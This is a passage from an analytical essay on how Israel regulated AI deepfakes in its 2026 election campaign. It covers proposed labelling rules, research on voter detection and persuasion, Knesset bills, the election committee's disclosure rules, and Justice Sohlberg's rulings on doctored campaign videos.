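An appendix to the opinion proposes guidelines for the committee chair to issue, covering both the AI mark and the existing duty to identify campaign material. Each type of disclosure would have its own uniform symbol and hashtag. Voters should see the mark before they take in the message, without clicking, expanding or searching. The chair could also set separate symbols for AI-created and AI-altered content. This would partly address Shwartz Altshuler's objection to generic labels, though neither symbol would identify which part of the content is false.

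A video would carry the symbol for its whole length and name the body behind it at the beginning and end. Audio would open with a short spoken notice, repeated at reasonable intervals in a long recording. In a private message, the mark would have to be visible on receipt, and the sender's name would have to be that of a party, list, candidate or body active in the election. An AI-generated sender name or picture would need its own mark.

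The proposals for social media cover people as well as posts. Anyone running an account for a party would have to disclose this in the profile description. Everyone who works for a campaign for money or its equivalent, including freelancers, would have to do the same on their personal accounts until the election is over. This would expose staff who pose as ordinary supporters, but it would also require a junior designer to disclose her employer on an account she uses to talk to friends. The opinion does not discuss whether a narrower rule, limited to posts about the election, would be enough.

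The appendix also proposes a "presumption of payment". If activity is plainly inauthentic, the chair would presume that somebody had paid or would pay for it, so it would need a mark. Signs would include a mass of likes from foreign profiles, a network of linked accounts created at the same time, or content that looks like professional AI work. The accused could rebut the presumption. The idea comes from the broadcasting regulator's rules on covert advertising, and it addresses the failure of proof in the "Big Bots" case more directly than the institute's other proposals. But there must be an identifiable person to answer the presumption, and polished AI content is a weak sign of payment now that any volunteer can make it.

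Ravia and Hammer (2026) report in *Israel Issues Deepfake Disclosure Rules for Election Campaign Publications* that the committee issued disclosure rules on 26 July.

### Whether voters can tell

The institute begins its argument for labels with evidence that people cannot recognise AI content unaided. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (Frank and colleagues, 2023) tested about 3,000 people in the United States, Germany and China on text, images and audio, and many of the results were close to guessing. In a 2025 study by Högemann, Betke and Thomas, participants' success rate at identifying synthetic images was often only 52 to 54 per cent. Stefkovics and Gere (2026) found that people in 27 European countries could barely distinguish AI-generated news items from human-written ones. The institute's researchers also cite an audio experiment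 in which people caught about 73 per cent of the fake clips after receiving a warning, explanations and examples.

The audio figure is well above chance, but a campaign that reaches a million people could still succeed even if most of them recognized the fake. The researchers add, fairly, that participants in such experiments know to look for fakes, unlike a voter scrolling through a family WhatsApp group. But the voter also knows who sent the item and can wait to see whether a newspaper reports it.

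The argument has a further gap, because recognising that something is synthetic differs from recognising that it is false. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a sceptical review published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. On average, people were good at spotting false news, and they erred more often by doubting true news than by believing false news. A voter may not notice that an image is artificial and still not believe that Bennett has made a pact with the Arab parties. Labels on harmless AI content could also add to people's excessive doubt of true news.

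The institute says Israelis are especially exposed. It cites OECD figures that put 38 per cent of Israeli adults at the lowest levels of literacy, against an average of 27 per cent, and says that more than 80 per cent of Israelis use chatbots daily. The literacy figure measures reading, which is a rough guide to how well people can judge a video. The chatbot figure looks high, because in December 2025 Shwartz Altshuler cited the same source, the Israel Internet Association, as finding that 85 per cent had ever used ChatGPT and 76 per cent used it frequently.

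### How much AI moves voters

Whether voters recognise AI material would matter less if it had little influence on them. Simon and Altay argue that its influence is generally overestimated. They rely on older research on campaigning, including an analysis of 40 field experiments in which the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. They argue that more content does not help a campaign much because voters' attention is limited and most people get their news from a few sources they trust.

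The Likud image doesn't fit this argument well. Simon and Altay ask why fakes from untrusted sources would confuse anyone, but this one came from the governing party's official accounts, which its supporters presumably trust, although those supporters were also the voters who least needed persuading.

Conversation with a chatbot may differ from advertising. The institute cites *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), which found in experiments with nearly 77,000 participants that chatbots could change political opinions. However, the study attributed this effect mostly to how developers trained and instructed the models, and found that personalisation contributed little, which weakens the institute's emphasis on messages made for each voter. Simon and Altay accept that chatbots persuade, but note that experimenters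 pay people to talk to chatbots and that a campaign would struggle to get voters to talk to one.

The risk that chatbots will give voters biased political advice also depends on how many people ask them about politics. Simon and Altay cite a 2024 survey in which only seven per cent of people used generative AI for political news and information, and 27 per cent trusted it for that. The Israeli figures on chatbot use are far higher, but they count use for any purpose.

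### What a label can do

Gallegos and colleagues (2026) tested labels in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some participants were told that an AI had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages shifted opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average. Labels made no significant difference to that shift, although most participants believed the label they saw.

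This is strong evidence about AI-written text, which the institute wanted the law to cover, but weaker evidence about deepfakes. An argument for a policy is equally good or bad whoever wrote it, so a label gave readers no obvious reason to discount it. A photograph persuades because it seems to be evidence that something happened, and a label removes that reason to believe it. Labels probably matter more for photographs, though the experiment did not test this.

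The institute also hopes that disclosure will reduce the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, showed more than 15,000 Americans real political scandals along with fictional responses from the politicians involved. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. The tactic worked against written reports but largely failed against video, the kind of evidence that deepfakes put in doubt. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was common, so video may now offer less protection against such false claims.

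The proposed label would probably not help in either case. The damaging recording usually comes from a leaker or a journalist, who has no reason to put an AI mark on genuine footage. The politician can still say that a rival made it and broke the law by leaving the mark off. Proof of where authentic recordings came from would be more useful. The opinion recommends stronger verification of provenance in general terms, but its proposed clause deals only with marking AI content.

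The researchers anticipated the objection that labels do not change minds, and cite Gallegos and colleagues themselves. They answer that persuasion is the wrong measure, because a label is meant to tell voters when AI made or altered what they are seeing, so that they can decide with that knowledge even if their decision stays the same. The researchers also do not think it matters that some users will crop the label out, since people can already photograph a poster without the publisher's name, and that is not treated as a reason to allow anonymous posters.

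They add that a duty to label creates a norm that others can use, which seems to be their best practical argument. If a party publishes an unlabeled deepfake, a rival or a journalist can point to the missing label, and the chair can act on it without ruling on whether the message was true or how many votes it changed.

The right to know is a stronger argument for labelling some content than other content. Voters need to know when a scene showing a rival's face is invented. They learn little from hearing that a chatbot drafted a party's post about housing, because section 2A1 requires a name, so they already know whose post it is, and the party is responsible for the words either way. On this reasoning, the duty should cover images and sound that could pass for real recordings, whatever software produced them. This is closer to the bill's draft than to the institute's text.

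## How the Central Elections Committee and the Knesset responded

Until the summer of 2026, Israeli law had no specific rule on AI in campaigning. Anyone who wanted a deepfake removed had to persuade the committee chair that it broke section 13 of the Election Propaganda Law, which bans "unfair interference" but does not mention falsehood or software. Justice Sohlberg was willing to order the removal of particular fakes under that section, but he left it to the Knesset to decide on any general duty to label AI content.

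There is a good case for the chair's restraint. He rules alone and quickly, and an order takes political speech away from voters while they are deciding. Nobody can correct a mistaken order after the vote. A wider reading of section 13 would also widen the criminal law. A labelling duty needs details, such as which software it covers and how large the letters must be. The Knesset is better placed to choose those details than a judge with two litigants and one image before him, because it can first hear from platforms, researchers and every political party.

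The Knesset has difficulty regulating elections because its members compete in them. In 2019, Melcer acted only after Likud had held up the bill and refused the accord.

### The Lapid and Bennett petitions

The first deepfake case came in 2021, when Yesh Atid, Lapid's party, petitioned against Facebook Israel and the association "Yes to Peace" for the removal of a video the association had posted on Facebook. In the video, a figure purporting to be Lapid gave an election speech. Justice Uzi Vogelman wrote that a deepfake could convince even a sophisticated viewer. He also saw a danger beyond any single fake, and S. Horowitz quotes him asking, "If everything can be faked, why believe anything at all?"

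Likud's image of Bennett and Lapid led to two decisions in 2026. Sohlberg dismissed the first petition by Bennett's party, case 12/26, on 29 January, apparently because the party had not given Likud prior notice. In case 15/26, the party asked him to make Likud remove the image and publish a clarification that it was doctored. The party submitted no expert opinion or other evidence that AI was involved.

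On 12 February Sohlberg ordered Likud to remove the image from every platform. He held that the image broke section 13, partly because it looked authentic, and that the tool used to make it did not matter. In his view, political speech did not include the "freedom to fabricate reality". He added that a clear notice that software had made the image and that it did not represent reality might well have prevented the near-certainty of deception.

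Shwartz Altshuler had proposed banning all AI-generated depictions of rivals. Sohlberg's test instead allows a party to publish an AI picture of a rival if nobody is likely to think it is real, and it prohibits deceptive photomontages even if they are made by hand. This protects more satire than the proposed ban would have. The victim also does not have to prove how a rival made the image, which Bennett's party could not do.

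Sohlberg refused to order a correction because the party had waited a week to file and a correction might "resurrect" the image. The second reason is sensible, but it means that a party caught posting a fake only has to take it down, after most of its likely audience has already seen it. He also declined to require labelling, saying that the legislature should have the chance to regulate first.

### Three bills

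Eitan Ginzburg, a Knesset member who sat on the Central Elections Committee, had raised the subject with Sohlberg before the campaign. According to ynetnews' *AI disinformation and foreign meddling put Israel's 2026 election integrity to the test*, which appears to date from 2025, he asked for labels on AI content and for disclosure of how campaigns use AI to target voters. He also wanted the committee to appoint an AI adviser. In the same article, State Comptroller Matanyahu Englman warned that the integrity of the elections was in danger and that neither the government nor the committee was ready for foreign influence.

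The first of the 2026 bills, which Mickey Levy submitted on 2 February, would require parties, candidates, elected officials and anyone acting for them to disclose when they had used a bot to publish content. In the 90 days before an election and on election day, it would also bar them from using one in a way that might make propaganda look like a person's independent opinion. The committee chair would design the disclosure symbol and could issue restraining orders.

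Levy defined a bot broadly, as any automated or semi-automated system or account that works without direct and continuous human involvement, so a party that scheduled its posts overnight might need a notice. But the bill would bind only political actors and those working for them. A petitioner would still have to prove that a party was behind a network, as in the "Big Bots" case.

Ginzburg's bill, dated 11 May, went further. Besides its AI label, it would:

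- require an advertisement on a social network to state the location of the account that published it;
- ban election advertisements spread through coordinated inauthentic activity;
- triple the maximum penalties under section 17, from six months in prison to 18, with fines rising in proportion;
- let the chair order an advertisement's immediate removal before hearing the other side, if waiting could cause severe and irreversible harm, and then hold a hearing within 24 hours.

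Ginzburg defined coordinated inauthentic activity as at least two accounts acting together to increase the spread of content while hiding the publisher's identity, location or purpose, or the nature of an account. The accounts could be real or fake, and run by people or software. This describes influence operations better than a definition of bots does, since paid staff can do the same work. But the threshold is low enough that a candidate and an adviser might meet it if the adviser shared the candidate's advertisement from a personal account that concealed their connection.

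The bill's explanatory notes argue that parties repeatedly break the propaganda rules as a calculated risk, because they expect to gain more than they lose. This is persuasive, but prosecutors have almost never charged anyone under section 17, so tripling the penalty would change little. The 24-hour procedure would probably have mattered more. The existing section 17B requires the chair to let the other side respond before issuing an order, and a video can reach most of its audience in that time. However, the new power would cover only breaches of the disclosure rules and the ban on coordinated activity, not section 13, the ground on which Bennett won.

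The labelling duty that became law was part of a broader elections bill, which the Knesset's constitution committee was considering in June. The bill also proposed extending section 2A1's duty to name the source beyond the 90-day campaign period, for contestants, bodies tied to parties and bodies active in the election. In its June opinion, the institute supported this extension and asked the Knesset to include advertisements that anyone else paid for, as the Beinisch Committee had wanted. Otherwise, a private buyer could still run anonymous political advertisements for most of the year.

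The duty to disclose AI and other digital manipulation became section 2A2, the number Ginzburg had given his ban on coordinated accounts. The Knesset had legislated in time for the October election, which Shwartz Altshuler had doubted it could do. Sohlberg's decision to wait did less harm than those who had criticized delay under Melcer might have predicted.

### The rules of 26 July

Section 2A2(a) contains the duty, and the Central Elections Committee published its rules on 26 July under section 2A2(b). As Ravia and Hammer describe the rules, a publisher can comply with either a written notice or one of two standard symbols, one for content made entirely or mostly by digital means and the other for content materially altered by digital means.

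A written notice must say either that the content, or a specified part of it, was created digitally and is not an original recording, or that digital editing materially changed it. This partly answers Shwartz Altshuler's objection that viewers of a labelled image cannot tell which part is fake. However, a party can avoid giving this explanation by using the symbol instead.

The notice must stand on a plain background in a contrasting colour, in a prominent place and in the language of the content. On a printed item or digital image, the letters must be at least 5 per cent of the item's height (3 centimetres on a 60-centimetre poster) or 10 points, whichever is larger. In a video, the notice must stay on screen throughout and measure at least 5 per cent of the screen's height or width, whichever is greater. An audio recording must carry a spoken notice at the beginning and the end, at about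 the same speed and volume as the rest of the recording.

Anyone who follows these instructions is presumed to have met the duty in section 2A2(a). This gives campaigns certainty, but other legal requirements still apply, including those on accuracy, so a properly labelled fake video could break section 13.

### What the institute obtained

| Point | The institute's proposal | The law and the rules |
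|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | AI systems only | Any "digital means" |
| Content covered | Anything, including text, that a reasonable person might assume no AI had made | Material that people could mistake for authentic content |
| Created or altered | The chair could set two separate symbols | Two separate symbols, or a written notice |
| Video | A symbol for the whole length | A notice for the whole length, with a minimum size |
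| Audio | A spoken notice at the start, repeated in long recordings | A spoken notice at the start and the end |

The rules match the institute's recommendations most closely on how a notice should look and sound. The chair also issued guidelines, as the institute had suggested. The scope of the duty is much closer to the draft, with which the institute had openly disagreed on this point. The rules still refer to "digital means" and to content that was not "originally recorded". This wording is probably better for voters because it also covers fakes made without AI.

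The institute had asked for a duty to put the tool's name and the date in a file's metadata, and for a presumption that somebody has paid for plainly inauthentic activity. Ravia and Hammer mention neither in their summary. The institute's guidelines would also have required parties to label AI content made by others when they shared it for the campaign, and required paid celebrities to state openly that they were campaigning.

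The similarities do not prove that the institute influenced the rules. The draft bill already distinguished between creating and editing content, which could explain the two symbols. The institute took some of its ideas from a European code of practice and from Israel's rules on television advertising, and the committee's staff could have read both. The evidence of a link with Ginzburg is firmer. The notes to his bill explain the definition of an AI system in a passage almost identical to one in the institute's opinion, which came six weeks later. Either the institute helped with the bill or both texts drew on a common source. But the Knesset did not use his definition.

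### Handshakes, soldiers and burning streets

On the day the rules came out, Sohlberg ordered the finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, and his Religious Zionism party to delete an AI-generated video. It showed Gadi Eisenkot, a former army chief who led the Yashar party, shaking hands with the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, before Mansour Abbas, leader of the Arab party Ra'am, joined them. Yashar and the association Voters in Israel had petitioned against the video, ynet reported.

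A caption beside the video disclosed the use of AI, but Sohlberg considered it insufficient because of its wording and because Facebook's layout meant people would not always notice it. According to Israel National News' *Precedential ruling against AI election ads* (2026), he ordered the video removed from every platform the party controlled. He again based the order on section 13, not on the new disclosure duty.

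He found that the scene showed an event that never happened and falsely suggested a political connection between Eisenkot and Mansour Abbas. The first finding is simple, but the second is closer to the kind of judgment a chair should avoid, because campaigns normally argue about whether one politician would work with another. Smotrich could have made the same claim in a speech. The order is therefore easiest to defend as a ruling on the invented handshake.

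The new rules did not end such videos. A Likud video from the same week showed Eisenkot turning away from a figure in an "Israeli unity" shirt and embracing Mansour Abbas. Critics thought the figure resembled Eisenkot's son Gal, who died in the fighting in Gaza in December 2023. Likud denied intending the resemblance and replaced the figure with a woman, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel must enforce its new election rules for the age of AI*. A label could have shown viewers that the scene was artificial, but it would not have addressed the complaint that the video was cruel.

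Eisenkot then lost a case over a video of his own. Sohlberg (2026) recounts in *תב"כ 87/26* that on 10 July Eisenkot posted a video of two and a quarter minutes, in which he walked and spoke in front of mostly AI-generated scenes. These showed soldiers in battle, at a ceremony, and knocking on a door, apparently to tell a family of a casualty. Likud petitioned under section 2A, which bans the use of a public body's assets, including intangible ones, in election propaganda.

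Eisenkot's lawyers replied that AI gave him no privileged access to anything public, since every candidate could generate the same soldiers. They also argued that a separate provision governed the use of the army in campaigns and applied only in the last 90 days before the election, which had not yet begun. Sohlberg held that the two provisions could operate side by side and that section 2A applied all year. He reasoned that the same video with actors in army uniform would clearly use the uniform, an intangible public asset, and he saw no difference in substance when software generated the actors.

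He accepted that anyone can use AI, but said equality is only one of the section's purposes. The section also reserves public assets for public use and protects the army's non-political image, and Eisenkot's video harmed both purposes. On 6 August he ordered the video's removal and awarded Likud 5,000 shekels in costs. He left open whether a brief or marginal appearance of a uniform would break the law. He acknowledged the risk that propaganda rules could restrict political debate too much, but said Eisenkot had many other ways to express the same message.

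As in the Bennett case, the technology made no difference to the result. A disclosure notice would not have helped Eisenkot either, because nobody had complained that viewers would think the soldiers were real. The process can also be slow. In this case, Likud waited 11 days to petition, Sohlberg declined to issue an interim order, partly because of that delay, and the video stayed up for almost four weeks.

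On 1 October Sohlberg rejected two petitions against another video by Smotrich and his party. According to אטינגר (2026), in *סולברג על סרטון ה-AI שפרסם סמוטריץ'*, it depicted the Supreme Court's president, Isaac Amit, and the attorney general, Gali Baharav-Miara, as demonstrators whom police dragged through burning streets. Sohlberg wrote that the video was hard for him to watch and in very bad taste, but he found no legal ground to remove it and left it to the voters to judge. He may have ruled differently on the handshake video because Section 13 protects contestants, and neither Amit nor Baharav-Miara was one. The decision is also good evidence that he was applying a legal test and not removing whatever offended him, since the targets included the president of his own court.

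### How much AI the campaign contained

Researchers at Israel's Open University analysed more than 50,000 social media posts by politicians and parties. Almost 15 per cent contained AI-generated deepfakes, Kennedy (2026) reported in *Inside the world's first 'AI election'* on the day of the vote. Likud had the highest proportion, just under a third of its posts, and Netanyahu used AI in more than a quarter of his.

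That amounts to roughly 7,500 posts, far more than a chair could examine one petition at a time. The count includes posts that nobody would take for real photographs, such as Kennedy's example of Eisenkot holding a baby with Mansour Abbas's face. She does not say how many posts carried the required notice, so the count cannot show whether parties obeyed the law.

The disinformation researcher Ifigenia Moutzi examined election posts from the start of October for Kennedy and found that AI content received nearly three times as many likes as other content. One popular post was a parody of the video game Grand Theft Auto in which Eisenkot robbed politicians on the right of their votes. Likes do not measure belief or votes, and parties may have used AI for the material they expected to do well. Still, the parody suggests that AI is useful to a campaign largely because it can produce ridicule that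 people enjoy sharing, and a label does nothing to reduce that. The Central Elections Committee told Kennedy that fakes could leave a lasting impression even when labelled.

### Accounts that nobody signs for

Every order in the campaign's deepfake cases concerned material on a politician's or party's own accounts. The Jerusalem Post doubted in an editorial that labels would do much about anonymous pages and unofficial supporters, and called for a fast complaints process and meaningful penalties. According to ynet, the Knesset's research centre warned in July that an open language model was now enough to create thousands of fake accounts that argue in fluent Hebrew.

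Platforms can act against such accounts without knowing which party benefits. The Jerusalem Post reported that TikTok banned paid political promotion, required labels on realistic AI content and prohibited coordinated accounts that hide who runs them. TikTok also said it would remove fabrications that could mislead voters even if they were labeled, which is stricter than the Israeli disclosure duty. It can detect some files, but not all, from data about their origin and invisible watermarks. TikTok itself decides what is misleading. By its own count, it removed more than 40 covert operations worldwide in half a year.

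The police can investigate suspects and gather evidence for a prosecution, which neither the platforms nor the chair can do. *The Israel Police's Responsibility for the Integrity, Fairness, and Honesty of Elections*, an August paper for the institute (Levi and Lavi, 2026), treats the police and the committee as partners. The police investigations branch handles suspected election offences, including unlawful propaganda, and Levi and Lavi want it to deal better with offences committed through technology. An investigation might find who paid for a network of accounts, which nobody could prove in the "Big Bots" case.

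The objection is political, because the police answer to the national security minister, Itamar Ben Gvir, who led a party in the same election. Levi and Lavi cite the attorney general's warning that police might do too much or too little in a campaign to suit political interests. They also report that only 39 per cent of Jewish Israelis and 25 per cent of Arab Israelis trust the police. The committee's chair, a Supreme Court justice, is more independent but can rule only on what petitioners bring. The State Comptroller's office found that, as of March 2026, Israel had no authority in charge of coordinating its response to foreign influence online.
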